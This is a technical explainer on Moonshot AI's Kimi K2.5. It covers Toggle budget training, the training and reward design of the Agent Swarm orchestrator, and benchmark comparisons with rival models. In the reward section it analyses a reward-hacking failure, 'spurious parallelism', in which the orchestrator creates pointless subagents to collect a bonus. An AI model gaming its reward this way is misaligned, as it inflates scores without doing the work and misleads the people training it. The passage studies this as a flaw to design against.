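*GLM-5V-Turbo* (2026), from the Chinese developer Z.ai, reports a similar experience with a different model. Z.ai used reinforcement learning on more than 30 types of task at once, and the tasks interfered with each other less than they often do in supervised fine-tuning. The finished model kept the coding ability of the text-only model it was built on. Z.ai also saw abilities decline when the training left them out, especially those least related to the tasks it included. Moonshot's three tests all measure question answering, so they would not have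 detected a loss in, for instance, creative writing.

### Toggle

Reasoning models often check the same result several times, and every extra token adds time and expense. Moonshot had previously trained models to stay within a token budget, but they learned to keep their reasoning short even on hard problems where they were allowed more tokens. Toggle is meant to avoid this by switching the budget on and off during reinforcement learning.

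In the budget phase, a correct answer earns its reward only if it fits the budget. This limit applies only to problems where the model's share of correct attempts is at least a threshold, λ. After a set number of training rounds, the free phase begins, and correct answers of any length earn the full reward. The two phases keep alternating.

Each problem's token budget is a chosen percentile of the lengths of the model's correct answers at the start of training. Suppose the model solves a problem in five of eight attempts, and those answers use 4,000, 5,000, 6,000, 9,000 and 14,000 tokens. With the 50th percentile, the budget is the middle value, 6,000. The model's success rate of 62.5 per cent is above a λ of 50 per cent, so the limit applies.

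If the model later makes the same eight attempts in a budget phase, only the three shortest correct answers earn a point. Training then makes the 5,000-token answer more likely and discourages the 9,000-token one as much as a wrong answer. In a free phase, all five correct answers earn a point, so training encourages both of those answers. The budget stays fixed even as the answers get shorter. Moonshot has not published its own threshold, percentile or phase length.

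Moonshot AI tested Toggle on K2 Thinking. The model's output became 25 to 30 per cent shorter on average, with almost no loss of accuracy, and it repeated fewer checks and routine calculations. When Moonshot trained the model only on maths and programming problems, its answers on GPQA-Diamond and MMLU-Pro also became shorter, with a slight loss of accuracy. Moonshot did not publish a comparison with a model trained under a permanent budget, so the benefit of alternating, which was the reason for inventing the method, is less clear than the saving.

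K2.5 used fewer tokens than the released K2 Thinking on six of the seven tests for which Moonshot gives both figures. It averaged 25,000 tokens on the AIME 2025 maths competition, compared with 30,000 for K2 Thinking, and 18,000 on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, compared with 25,000. On the seventh test, GPQA-Diamond, it used slightly more, 14,000 compared with 13,000. The two models differ in many ways besides Toggle, so these figures don't isolate its effect. K2.5 was still wordy by the standards of early 2026. Google's Gemini 3 Pro used 28 to 50 per cent fewer tokens on the same seven tests.

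## How Agent Swarm works and is trained

Agent Swarm saves time by running several copies of K2.5 at once, whereas Toggle does so by shortening one model's reasoning. One copy, the orchestrator, divides the task, creates the subagents and combines their results.

Developers had built teams of agents before, but they usually fixed the roles and the order of work in advance. Moonshot traces its approach to June 2025, when an employee was writing a program to have Kimi collect stock-market news every day. After writing about a hundred lines of if-else rules, she realised she was coding a multi-agent system by hand, according to a post on the Kimi blog. Moonshot set out to have the model design the team instead.

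### One run, step by step

The orchestrator has the tools of an ordinary K2.5 agent, such as web search, a browser and code execution, plus two more whose definitions Moonshot AI has published. `create_subagent` takes a name and a system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before any task), and `assign_task` takes a subagent's name and a description of the job. To research a hundred companies, the orchestrator might create a subagent called "company-researcher", with a system prompt that tells it to prefer official sources, and then assign it one company at a time.

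K2.5 only produces text, so the harness has to start the subagents. The orchestrator writes an `assign_task` call with the two fields filled in. For each call, the harness opens a new conversation with the model, beginning with the subagent's system prompt and the task, and runs any tools the subagent calls. If the orchestrator makes several `assign_task` calls at once, the subagents work in parallel. When a subagent finishes, the harness returns its final message to the orchestrator as the result of the call.

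Moonshot's most detailed example is a recording of the video game *Black Myth: Wukong* from beginning to end. The user gave K2.5 32 video files, 24 hours and 40 gigabytes in all. The task was to make a web page with a timeline of events and the moments when the player gained a level. The run went as follows:

1. The orchestrator listed the files and created 32 subagents, one for each video.
2. Each subagent extracted still frames from its video, looked at them and saved a description of the events in a file. The one that had the prologue extracted 82 frames.
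3. The subagents reported back, and the orchestrator read the 32 files.
4. The orchestrator chose scenes to show on the page, including boss fights, and created nine more subagents to cut them out as short clips.
5. The orchestrator built the web page itself.

This material would have been hard to fit into a single agent's context window. Even one small frame every ten seconds comes to 8,640 frames, or about 2.2 million tokens at 256 tokens a frame, which is more than eight times K2.5's window. Splitting the frames among 32 subagents gives each one about 69,000 tokens, roughly a quarter of the window.

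Moonshot calls this division context sharding. A single agent that fills its context window has to drop or summarise part of its history. In a swarm, the details stay with the subagent that found them, and the orchestrator sees only the results. *Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 is 'open,' 595GB, and built for agent swarms* quotes a Moonshot engineer on Reddit as saying that this lets the company "scale the total context length in a new dimension". But the orchestrator loses whatever a subagent leaves out of its report, and the subagent has to choose what to include without seeing the rest of the task. In the video run, the saved files reduced this problem because the orchestrator could read them as well as the short final messages.

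The video run is weaker evidence that K2.5 can decide for itself when to use a swarm, because the model was following standing instructions, in a file called AGENTS.md, to use parallel subagents for any video of 25 megabytes or more. Some of the delegation was unnecessary. In the one clip-cutting task that Moonshot shows in full, the orchestrator wrote the exact command and the subagent only had to run it. The orchestrator could have run all nine commands itself. Moonshot doesn't report how long the run took, how many tokens it used or whether the timeline was correct.

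Separate contexts can also make the parts of a result inconsistent. Sergey Alexashenko, a user quoted in the newsletter thezvi, asked the swarm to compile a spreadsheet. About 800 cells seemed correct, but the swarm had divided the work by rows, so each subagent used slightly different definitions for the columns. If it had divided the work by columns, a single subagent could have applied one definition to a whole column. The subagents could not communicate directly to agree on definitions. Moonshot's post on the swarm listed direct communication between subagents as a planned feature.

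### Training only the orchestrator

Moonshot trained the orchestrator with a method it calls Parallel-Agent Reinforcement Learning (PARL), which uses the same update formula as the rest of K2.5's reinforcement learning. The subagents ran on earlier checkpoints of the model, and their parameters stayed fixed during this training. The orchestrator treated their reports like pages returned by a search tool, and it could learn to request better reports and use them better.

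Moonshot AI froze the subagents partly to avoid crediting or blaming the wrong agent. Suppose ten subagents each look up a fact, and one makes a mistake that causes the final answer to be wrong. If every agent learned from the final score, training would discourage the nine that were right. After a correct answer, it would reward even a subagent that had found nothing useful. With frozen subagents, only the orchestrator learns from the score. It might learn to write clearer instructions or to have two subagents check a doubtful fact.

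The other reason was stability. If the subagents were also learning, a division of work that suited them in one round of training might fail a few rounds later, and the orchestrator would have to keep adjusting. Moonshot AI's help page *Agent Swarm Capabilities* compares this to a football team whose players all change tactics at once.

Freezing the subagents also let Moonshot save computing power by starting with small ones and moving to larger ones later. Moonshot does not give their sizes. The training system could also shift computing capacity between the orchestrator and the subagents as needed.

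The drawback is that the subagents never learn to work as a team. Training could have taught them to write reports that are easy to combine, or to point out when a column heading is ambiguous. The orchestrator also learns to manage the particular checkpoints it trained with, so it may divide the work too finely if the subagents in the finished product are more capable. Moonshot has not published a comparison with a swarm in which the subagents also learned, so it is unknown how much performance is lost.

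Even with freezing, the credit problem remains within the orchestrator's own work because one score covers the whole run. If the orchestrator divides a task well but combines the results badly, training discourages both. Zhang's (2026) survey, *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces*, identifies five decisions that an orchestrator has to learn: when to create a subagent, which one to give a job to, how to communicate, how to combine the results and when to stop. Zhang found no method among the survey's 84 works that explicitly trains the decision to stop. Zhang calls Moonshot's swarm the clearest public example of a trained orchestrator, but treats its scale as the company's claim because nobody has independently reproduced the training.

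### The reward

The orchestrator's score for each attempt has three parts:

r_PARL = λ₁ · r_parallel + λ₂ · r_finish + r_perf

The first term, r_parallel, is a bonus for creating subagents, and r_finish is a bonus for the share of assigned subtasks that the subagents complete. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ set the size of these bonuses. The last term, r_perf, is the score for the final result.

The bonus for creating subagents is meant to prevent what Moonshot calls serial collapse, in which the orchestrator falls back on working alone. An untrained orchestrator is likely to delegate badly. It may give vague instructions or fail to combine the answers, and so score lower than it would alone. Without the bonus, training would then make delegation rarer, leaving the orchestrator fewer attempts to learn from.

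The orchestrator can earn this bonus by creating many subagents with nothing useful to do, which Moonshot calls spurious parallelism. To discourage this, Moonshot added the bonus for finished subtasks, since a subagent with an impossible or meaningless task is less likely to finish.

Moonshot has not published the bonus weights or the exact definition of r_parallel. The table shows how the reward could work if each bonus ranged from 0 to 1, both weights started at 0.2, and a correct final answer earned 1 point.

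| Attempt | r_parallel | r_finish | r_perf | Early score | Score once the weights are zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Works alone, wrong answer | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Works alone, correct answer | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 subagents, 4 finish, wrong answer | 1 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.36 | 0 |
| 5 subagents, all finish, correct answer | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.4 | 1 |
| 50 subagents with trivial tasks, all finish, wrong answer | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.4 | 0 |

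Early in training, the failed attempt with five subagents scores higher than the failed attempt without any, so the orchestrator keeps delegating even before it succeeds. But if the bonuses stayed, a correct answer from a team would always score higher than the same answer from one agent, and the model would learn to create subagents for questions it could easily answer alone. Moonshot therefore gradually reduces both weights to zero during training, until only the final result counts.

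The last row shows a weakness in the bonus for finished subtasks. Trivial tasks are the easiest to finish, so fifty pointless subagents earn slightly more than five useful ones when one of the five fails. The bonus can discourage tasks that are too hard or too vague, but it does little to discourage tasks that are too easy, which keep adding to the reward until the weights reach zero.

Moonshot AI reports that both the reward and the average number of agents working in parallel rose during training. If parallel work increased after the bonuses ended, that would be good evidence that it helped the orchestrator even without them. Moonshot does not say when the bonus weights reached zero, so its curves don't show whether this happened.

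### Critical steps

With the bonuses gone, the orchestrator still had a reason to delegate, because Moonshot limited the length of each attempt. It measured length in critical steps, which count only the longest chain of work in each stage of a run:

CriticalSteps = Σₜ ( S_main(t) + maxᵢ S_sub,i(t) )

A step is roughly one tool call. In each stage t, the orchestrator takes S_main steps, usually one, to use a tool itself or launch a group of subagents. S_sub,i is the number of steps that subagent i takes, and "max" is the largest of these numbers in the group. The formula adds up all the stages. The idea comes from the critical path in parallel computing, the longest sequence of operations in which each must wait for the one before it.

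Suppose the orchestrator takes one step to launch three subagents, which need 20, 30 and 25 steps. The run has 1 + 30 = 31 critical steps, although the agents take 76 steps in total. If the orchestrator splits the 30-step part into two parts of 15, the longest part is now 25 steps, so the run has 26 critical steps, and the total is still 76. Splitting the 15-step parts again would not reduce the critical steps, because the orchestrator would still have to wait for the 25-step subagent.

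Suppose the limit is 40 critical steps. One agent doing the same 75 steps of work alone would run out of steps and fail, while the team would finish with 14 to spare. The final score alone therefore favours delegation on this kind of task, but not on one that a single agent can finish in ten steps.

Critical steps don't measure the total amount of work, so they don't reflect token use or cost. In the example, ten more subagents that each spend five steps on something useless would raise the total from 76 to 126 but leave the critical steps at 26, so adding them would bring neither a benefit nor a penalty. Critical steps also only approximate time, since a quick search counts the same as a slow download and the calculation assumes enough hardware to run every subagent at once.

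A swarm doesn't always use more tokens than a single agent. At every step, an agent processes its whole history again. If each step adds 2,000 tokens, an agent that works alone for 75 steps processes

2,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 75) = 5.7 million tokens.

Three subagents with separate histories of 20, 30 and 25 steps process only 2 million tokens between them. The saving in money is smaller because companies often charge less for text the model has already processed. Subagents can also cancel out the saving by repeating each other's searches. Moonshot warns on its help page that a swarm task uses several times as much credit as an ordinary agent task, though the page now describes the version that runs on K3.

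### Training tasks that favour parallel work

Moonshot also chose training tasks that are hard for one agent to finish within the limit. Some require wide search, and others require deep search, in which the orchestrator follows several lines of reasoning and combines them at the end. It added tasks modelled on real work, such as analysing long documents and downloading many files.

The task descriptions did not tell the orchestrator to work in parallel. A prompt might ask for the weather in Beijing, Shanghai and Guangzhou without mentioning subagents. The orchestrator had to learn that three searches at once use fewer critical steps than three in a row. In Moonshot's later tests, however, the definition of `assign_task` encouraged the model to launch several agents at once "whenever possible". The company doesn't say whether the orchestrator saw the same wording during training. If it did,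 it didn't learn to work in parallel entirely by trial and error.

Moonshot says the orchestrator also learns whether to use subagents, and its engineers said on Reddit that the system sometimes decides a task doesn't need them. But the early bonuses, the step limit and the choice of tasks all favour delegation. Moonshot has not published how often K2.5 works alone on simple tasks, or how often it makes the right choice, so there is much less evidence that it learned when not to delegate.

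### What others can rebuild

The weights that Moonshot released include the orchestrator's training. The company also published the two tool definitions, the system prompt it used in its swarm tests and the step limits. The prompt describes the model as an expert at collecting information, lists its tools and includes an instruction to work efficiently, but it has no rules for dividing up a task. The step limits varied by test. On BrowseComp, a test of difficult web research, the orchestrator could take only 15 steps and each subagent could take 100, so the orchestrator could hardly complete a long search without delegating.

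Moonshot did not release the harness with the model, so Agent Swarm ran only in the company's hosted beta. Two days after the launch, the company's engineers said they planned to give developers the harness once it was more stable. Moonshot also kept the training tasks and the frozen checkpoints private. Outsiders could still build their own software to run a swarm with K2.5.

K2.5 can do some planning for a team of agents even in an ordinary chat. On launch day, Willison asked it to break a small software project into ten tasks for parallel coding agents. It produced ten realistic tasks and worked out which depended on others. Willison had specified the number of tasks and the use of parallel agents, so this tested how well K2.5 could divide the work but not whether it would choose to.

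*The swarm that designs itself*, by Peter Bhabra of Doubleword, a company that sells access to AI models, describes a full rebuild of Agent Swarm. The rebuild uses the same two tools and starts a new agent for every assigned task. Doubleword ran it on K2.6 to look for security flaws in 512 files of its own code, about 2.4 million tokens. The orchestrator created its own specialist agents, including one for unsafe file access. The run used 5.6 million tokens and cost about 6.70 dollars. Bhabra estimates that Claude Opus, working alone, would have needed about 300 million tokens, based on a run that covered only 7 per cent of the code. Doubleword also added agents that tried to disprove each finding, and they rejected about half. Moonshot's published design has no such stage, so although the rebuild shows that the tools work outside Moonshot's service, it doesn't show how well Moonshot's own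 harness performed.

*SwarmBench* (Gao, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested K2.5 and nine other models as orchestrators. The orchestrators could not use tools or answer tasks themselves, and their subagents were smaller models from other companies, such as GPT-5-mini. K2.5 ran more subagents at once than any other model, which suggests that its tendency to run them in parallel carries over to other harnesses. But Gemini 3 Flash saved more time with fewer subagents at once. K2.5 came second on two of the three delegation tasks but ninth of ten in average accuracy. Gao and colleagues conclude that time savings depend less on the number of subagents than on how well the orchestrator organises them, for example by avoiding repeated work and unnecessary waiting. K2.5 was trained with subagents based on its own earlier checkpoints, so unfamiliar subagents may have put it at a disadvantage.

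Moonshot's open-source coding assistant also uses subagents, but in a simpler way. Moonshot's *Agents and subagents* describes three built-in types: one for writing code, one for exploring existing code without changing it, and one for planning. As in the swarm, each subagent has its own context and returns only its result. The main agent chooses among these built-in types, whereas the swarm's orchestrator writes a new system prompt for each subagent it creates.

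## Experiments on Agent Swarm

Moonshot AI compared the swarm with a single K2.5 agent on two public benchmarks and one of its own, and the swarm scored higher on all three. It is less clear how much of the gain came from having many agents, because the single agent often worked under worse conditions.

### The tests and the scores

BrowseComp, an OpenAI benchmark, has 1,266 questions whose answers are short and easy to check but hard to find. A question might ask for a research paper whose first author studied at one university and whose fourth author at another. An agent may have to look through hundreds of papers to find it. The score is the percentage of correct answers.

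WideSearch has 200 tasks, half in English and half in Chinese. Each asks for a table of facts, such as the fees and entry requirements of a long list of university courses. Moonshot reports the item-level F1 score, which treats every cell of the table as a separate item. Precision is the share of the agent's cells that are right, and recall is the share of the correct table's cells that the agent found. F1 combines them:

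F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose the correct table has 100 cells and the agent submits 80, of which 72 are right. Its precision is 90 per cent, its recall is 72 per cent and its F1 is 80 per cent.

An agent can do fairly well on item-level F1 and still almost never get a whole table right. *WideSeek-R1* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested DeepSeek-R1, an older Chinese model, as a single agent. The model's item-level F1 was 41.3 per cent, but only 0.4 per cent of its tables were entirely correct. Moonshot does not report the latter figure for K2.5.

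Moonshot's in-house test covers searching the open web, downloading large numbers of files, reading more than 100 documents and writing texts of over 100,000 words. Moonshot designed the tasks to reward dividing up the work. It does not say how many tasks there are or explain how they are scored.

Moonshot AI reports these results, with other companies' models working alone:

| Model | BrowseComp | WideSearch | In-house test |
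|---|---|---|---|
| K2.5 swarm | 78.4 | 79.0 | 58.3 |
| One K2.5 agent | 60.6 | 72.7 | 41.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37.0 | 76.2 | 45.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 65.8 | – | – |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 77.9 | – | – |

The swarm beat the single K2.5 agent by 17.8 points on BrowseComp, 6.3 on WideSearch and 16.7 on the in-house test. On the last two, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 beat the single K2.5 agent but lost to the swarm. Moonshot did not test Opus with subagents.

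### A single agent that starts afresh

When the single agent in this table filled its context window, Moonshot counted the task as a failure. The swarm was less likely to run out of context because each subagent has its own window. Some of the swarm's lead may therefore come from the extra context rather than from coordination among agents.

Moonshot also ran BrowseComp with a simple form of context management called discard-all, which it took from DeepSeek. When the agent's history reaches a set length, the harness deletes all of it and the agent starts again from the original question. A single K2.5 agent scored 74.9 this way, which narrows the swarm's lead from 17.8 points to 3.5.

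It may seem odd that an agent does better after losing all its work. Feng, Su and colleagues (2026), in *AgentSwing*, explain it by splitting success into two probabilities:

P(success) = P(agent finishes) × P(answer is right, if it finishes)

An agent with a long history often finishes, but its answer is less reliable because the history is full of false leads. Discard-all gives the agent several attempts with a short history, though each is less likely to finish. If each attempt has a 30 per cent chance of finishing, the chance that at least one of four independent attempts finishes is 1 − 0.7⁴, or about 76 per cent. If 75 per cent of the finished answers are right, the agent succeeds 57 per cent of the time. A long-history agent that finishes 90 per cent of the time but is right in half of those cases would succeed 45 per cent of the time.

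Feng and colleagues tested discard-all with three other open-weight models on 200 BrowseComp questions. The method raised GPT-OSS-120B's score from 39.5 to 50.5 per cent, DeepSeek-V3.2's from 43.5 to 58.0 and Tongyi DeepResearch's from 48.0 to 58.0. These gains of 10 to 14.5 points are close to the 14.3 that K2.5 gained. The agents could take up to 400 turns, and context management helped little when the limit was much smaller. Moonshot does not give the limit it used for discard-all, so K2.5 might have scored above 74.9 with a higher one.

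*Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) offers a theoretical reason why a single agent can catch up. In its model, errors grow with the square of the number of steps in one context. If one context holds ten searches of ten steps each, the error is proportional to 100², or 10,000. With ten fresh contexts, it falls to 10 × 10², or 1,000, plus a small penalty each time one context passes on its result. The reduction is the same whether ten agents do the searches or one agent clears its history between them, but saving time requires several agents.

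Moonshot gives no score for a single agent with context management on WideSearch or the in-house test, so the swarm's lead over such an agent could also be smaller there. Discard-all would suit WideSearch poorly because each reset would erase the cells the agent had already found. A fairer comparison would be with an agent that saved each finished row to a file before clearing its history.

The comparison with Opus 4.5 has the same problem. Opus scored 37.0 on BrowseComp without context management. Elsewhere in the report, Moonshot lists 57.8 for Opus with context management, still well below K2.5's score.

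### Computing power and chance

The swarm probably did more work per question. On BrowseComp, Moonshot allowed the orchestrator 15 steps and each subagent 100, so ten subagents could make up to 1,000 tool calls in total. On WideSearch, the orchestrator and each subagent had a limit of 100 steps. On the in-house test, the orchestrator could take 100 steps and each subagent 50. Moonshot does not report how many steps or tokens the swarm and the single agent actually used, so readers cannot calculate how much more work the swarm's higher scores required. Moonshot says the swarm beat discard-all on BrowseComp with far fewer critical steps, but that measure counts only the longest chain of work.

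Results for another Chinese model suggest that scores depend partly on how much work the agents do. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) compares four setups on 200 BrowseComp questions. A team of agents came first, and discard-all came second with 66.0 per cent. An agent that kept only the beginning and the latest part of its history came third, and one that summarised its history came last. This ranking closely matched the number of steps each setup took, so the team may have won because it searched more.

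Chance matters most in the comparison with OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro, which the swarm beat by 0.5 points, or about six questions. Moonshot ran BrowseComp only once. If the questions are a random sample of possible ones, the standard error of the swarm's score is

√(0.784 × 0.216 / 1,266) ≈ 1.2 percentage points.

GPT-5.2 Pro's score has about the same error, and the difference between the two scores has an error of about 1.6 points, so a lead of 0.5 points is a tie. The 3.5-point lead over discard-all, about 44 questions, is roughly twice its standard error of 1.7. That lead is probably real, but its true size could easily be 1 point or 6. The true error should be somewhat smaller because both setups answered the same questions. The 17.8-point lead over the plain single agent is far too large to be due to chance.

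The WideSearch scores are averages of four runs, which reduces the effect of changing search results. Moonshot does not report how much the scores varied between tasks.

### Where "4.5 times faster" comes from

The speed claim is based only on WideSearch. Moonshot AI set target scores from 30 to 70 per cent and compared how long the swarm and a single agent took to reach them. It reports the times as multiples of a baseline that it does not define. At the 30 per cent target, the single agent took about 1.8 times the baseline and the swarm about 0.6, so the swarm was 3 times as fast. At 70 per cent, the single agent took over 7 times the baseline and the swarm about 1.6, which is the source of the claimed 4.5-fold speedup.

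Moonshot calls the swarm's time "near-constant", but it grows about 2.7-fold between the lowest and highest targets in these figures, while the single agent's time grows about 3.9-fold. The swarm's advantage increases as the target rises, at least up to 70 per cent. Moonshot gives no times for higher targets, although the single agent's final score was 72.7.

It is also unclear whether Moonshot measured the run times directly. The technical report labels the results "execution time", but the company's launch post describes the same range of 3 to 4.5 times as a reduction in critical steps, "translating to" a saving of up to 4.5 times in real time. If Moonshot calculated the times from the steps, the figure leaves out delays from slow web pages and waits for free hardware.

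Moonshot also says in its launch post that the swarm cut total running time by 80 per cent in internal evaluations, but does not name the tasks. That cut would make the swarm 5 times as fast, slightly more than the advertised maximum of 4.5 times. The 80 per cent may be a rounded version of the same result, since a 4.5-fold speed-up cuts running time by 78 per cent.

A single agent can also save time by making several tool calls at once, which *W&D* (2026) explores as an alternative to K2.5's subagents. An agent that needs the founding dates of ten companies can send ten searches together and read the results in one step. All ten results take up space in its context, but it doesn't have to write instructions for subagents. The search tool in Moonshot's swarm tests accepted several queries at once. Moonshot doesn't say whether the single agent in its speed test sent its queries together. If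 it sent them one at a time, some of the 4.5× speedup didn't come from subagents.

### Wide search in outside experiments

Outside researchers have also found large gains from parallel agents on wide search. Xu and colleagues trained a model with 4 billion parameters to act as both a lead agent and its subagents, of which up to ten could work at once. They also trained a single-agent version on the same data. The table shows item-level F1 on WideSearch, in per cent:

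| Model | One agent | Team |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20.1 | 31.2 |
| After training | 28.1 | 40.0 |

The team was 11 to 12 points ahead in both rows, so most of the benefit of dividing the work came without special training. Training mattered more as the team grew, and when the number of subagents reached ten, the untrained model's score fell while the trained model's kept rising. Xu and colleagues suspect that conflicting reports overwhelmed the untrained lead agent.

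On seven sets of questions with one fact to find rather than a whole table, the trained team averaged 59.0 per cent and the trained single agent 57.0 per cent. A team seems to be worthwhile mainly for broad searches.

The budgets in this experiment were unequal too. The single agent could take 50 turns. The lead agent could send out ten subagents in each of its ten turns, and each subagent could take 20 turns, so the subagents could take up to 2,000 in total. More turns alone would not have helped the single agent much, because the untrained model's score soon stopped rising when the researchers gave it more. They attribute this to its context filling up, the problem that context management addresses.

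The study also tests Moonshot's choice to train only the orchestrator in PARL. Xu and colleagues instead trained the lead agent and subagents together. When they used the trained model in only one of the two roles, item-level F1 rose by a similar amount whichever role it was. The score was highest with the trained model in both. K2.5 might therefore have performed better if its subagents had also been trained for teamwork, although they started out far more capable than the study's 4-billion-parameter model.

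Gao and colleagues, whose SwarmBench tested K2.5 as an orchestrator, also ran a comparison that roughly separates the effect of dividing a task from the effect of running its parts in parallel. Using GPT-5.4 as the orchestrator, they compared their swarm with AOrchestra, which also creates subagents but runs them one after another. The swarm scored 38.67 and AOrchestra 38.55 on 50 WideSearch tasks, so running the subagents in parallel made almost no difference to accuracy there. On questions about many long documents, the swarm scored 48.82 and AOrchestra 36.03, but the two systems differ in more than timing.

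K2.5 did badly in SwarmBench on the kind of work Moonshot had trained it to divide. It scored 12.05 on the WideSearch tasks, the second-lowest of ten orchestrators. When the task was to download a set of files, it scored 36.48, while GPT-5-mini working alone scored 45.66. These scores are not comparable with the 79.0 that Moonshot reported, because K2.5 had unfamiliar subagents and no tools, and saw only part of each task. But they show that K2.5's skill as an orchestrator doesn't carry over to every setup.

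### Programming, puzzles and documents

Teams can also help with long programming tasks if the agents check each other's work. *AutoSwarm* (Li, Li and Huang, 2026) describes a system in which a supervising agent states what each result must contain and reviews it before other agents can use it. On 20 long programming tasks, the system raised the share completed by 10.0 to 15.0 percentage points, depending on the model. Each task was run twice, so 15 points means six more successes in 40 attempts. Li and colleagues do not report a comparison with a single agent given the same token budget.

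They also tested different ways of organising a team of agents on 117 crafting puzzles from a simulation of the game Minecraft. In each puzzle, the agent receives some materials and is asked to make an item, which may be impossible. All the agents below used GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model.

| Organisation | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| One agent | 60.7% |
| Several agents working independently | 70.1% |
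| Three rounds of discussion, then a vote | 39.3% |
| One coordinator and three members | 48.7% |
| Coordinator and members, with one exchange between members | 52.1% |
| AutoSwarm | 74.4% |

A coordinator with agents that report back to it, the arrangement closest to Moonshot's, solved 14 fewer puzzles than one agent. OpenAI's own subagent mode also did slightly worse than one agent, at 59.0 per cent. Crafting is hard to divide, because each move changes the materials available for the next. Most of AutoSwarm's advantage came from review, and its score fell to 61.5 per cent without it. K2.5's published swarm includes a review only if the orchestrator assigns a subagent to do it.

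Document search looks more like the work K2.5's swarm was built for. In *AttriSwarm*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave each subagent one page and asked it to mark any evidence relevant to a question. A lead agent then wrote the answer. On questions about slides, an 8-billion-parameter model answered 68.43 per cent correctly in this system, compared with 57.14 per cent when it read all the retrieved pages together. But only the swarm had been trained for the task, and training raised its accuracy by an average of 18.94 points across their tests, more than its 11.29-point lead here. A test with up to 32 added irrelevant pages gives better evidence for separate contexts. As the number of irrelevant pages grew, a single agent cited more of the wrong pages and gave fewer correct answers.

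### Teams and single agents with equal budgets

Several studies have found that a team's advantage often disappears when a single agent gets the same amount of computation. In *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Tran and Kiela (2026) gave single agents and teams the same number of reasoning tokens for questions that require connecting several facts. The single agent did as well as the team or better with three families of models.

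Tran and Kiela's explanation starts from the data processing inequality, a result in information theory. It implies that a subagent's report cannot contain more information about the answer than the pages the subagent read. An agent that reads those pages itself therefore has at least as much information, provided it makes perfect use of its context. Tran and Kiela expect teams to become competitive when a single agent uses its context poorly. That is likely to happen in a WideSearch task, where an agent may have to read hundreds of pages to fill one table.

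*At Equal Inference Cost, Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent* (2026) found a similar result when the number of model calls was held equal. A three-role team scored 0.112 higher than the starting agent on a scale from 0 to 1, and an optimised single agent scored 0.097 higher. The difference between the two was well within chance. Both scored 0.739 even when the team used two to three times the computation.

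There is also some evidence in favor of teams. *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* (2026) compares them with self-consistency, in which one model answers a question several times and the most common answer is used. With similar compute on MMLU-Pro, agents that debated scored 1.3 points higher than self-consistency, and a system that combined the answers of several models scored 2.7 points higher.

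Much of this research is about debate, in which every agent works on the same question. K2.5's subagents usually work on different parts of a task, so a second subagent adds new material, not just a second opinion. The results apply better to BrowseComp, where the search is for a single answer, than to WideSearch.

*PACE* (2026) summarises a study in which Kim and colleagues tested 260 configurations of tool-using agents on six benchmarks. Teams helped less as the single agent got better, and they did worse than the single agent once its score passed about 45 per cent. K2.5 doesn't fit this pattern. Its single agent scored 60.6 on BrowseComp and 72.7 on WideSearch, and the swarm still improved both scores. The exception may be due more to the test than to the swarm, because the threshold is an average over many kinds of task and Moonshot's single agent lost points whenever its context overflowed.

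No published study has compared K2.5's swarm on WideSearch with a single K2.5 agent that has good context management and gets the same number of tokens. That comparison would best test Moonshot's case.

### 300 subagents in K2.6

Moonshot introduced the swarm under the slogan "Scaling Out, Not Just Up", meaning more agents as well as larger models, and it continued in that direction with K2.6. The new version raised the limit from 100 subagents to 300 and, as Zhang notes, the maximum number of coordinated steps from 1,500 to 4,000. A full K2.6 swarm can therefore work on more subtasks at once, but each subagent has slightly fewer steps on average, about 13 compared with 15 for K2.5.

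Zhang treats the new limits as a change in what Moonshot's service allows, not as evidence of better training. A higher limit helps only if the task has enough separate parts and the orchestrator can combine the results. A list of 300 companies has enough parts, but most BrowseComp questions probably don't.

Doubleword's search for security flaws, described above, gives a real cost for a K2.6 swarm. But Bhabra compared that cost with an estimate for Claude Opus, not with the cost of a single K2.6 agent on the same files, so the comparison doesn't show how much the swarm itself saved.

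## Moonshot's benchmark results against GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro

In most of Moonshot's published tests, K2.5 works alone rather than as a swarm. The company's main benchmark table compares it with OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro, three leading American models of January 2026. K2.5 does best at researching questions on the web, reading text in images and following long videos, and worst at software engineering and recalling facts.

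### Scores by ability

The table below gives fifteen of the results, in per cent. A star marks a score that Moonshot AI measured itself because it had no published score for that rival. The company set all three rivals to a high level of reasoning.

| Ability | Test | K2.5 | GPT-5.2 | Opus 4.5 | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning and knowledge | Humanity's Last Exam: expert-level questions in many fields | 30.1 | 34.5 | 30.8 | 37.5 |
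| | The same exam with web search and code | 50.2 | 45.5 | 43.2 | 45.8 |
| | AIME 2025: a school maths competition | 96.1 | 100 | 92.8 | 95.0 |
| | GPQA-Diamond: graduate-level science | 87.6 | 92.4 | 87.0 | 91.9 |
| | SimpleQA Verified: short factual questions, from memory | 36.9 | 38.9 | 44.1 | 72.1 |
| Coding | SWE-bench Verified: fixing real bugs in Python projects | 76.8 | 80.0 | 80.9 | 76.2 |
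| | Terminal-Bench 2.0: tasks on a command line | 50.8 | 54.0 | 59.3 | 54.2 |
| | CyberGym: reproducing known security flaws | 41.3 | – | 50.6 | 39.9* |
| Search | DeepSearchQA: research questions with several steps | 77.1 | 71.3* | 76.1* | 63.2* |
| | Seal-0: questions on which web pages conflict or mislead | 57.4 | 45.0 | 47.7* | 45.5* |
| Images | MMMU-Pro: university-level questions about images | 78.5 | 79.5* | 74.0 | 81.0 |
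| | OCRBench: reading text in images | 92.3 | 80.7* | 86.5* | 90.3* |
| | WorldVQA: identifying specific things in pictures | 46.3 | 28.0 | 36.8 | 47.4 |
| Video | LongVideoBench: questions about long videos | 79.8 | 76.5* | 67.2* | 77.7* |
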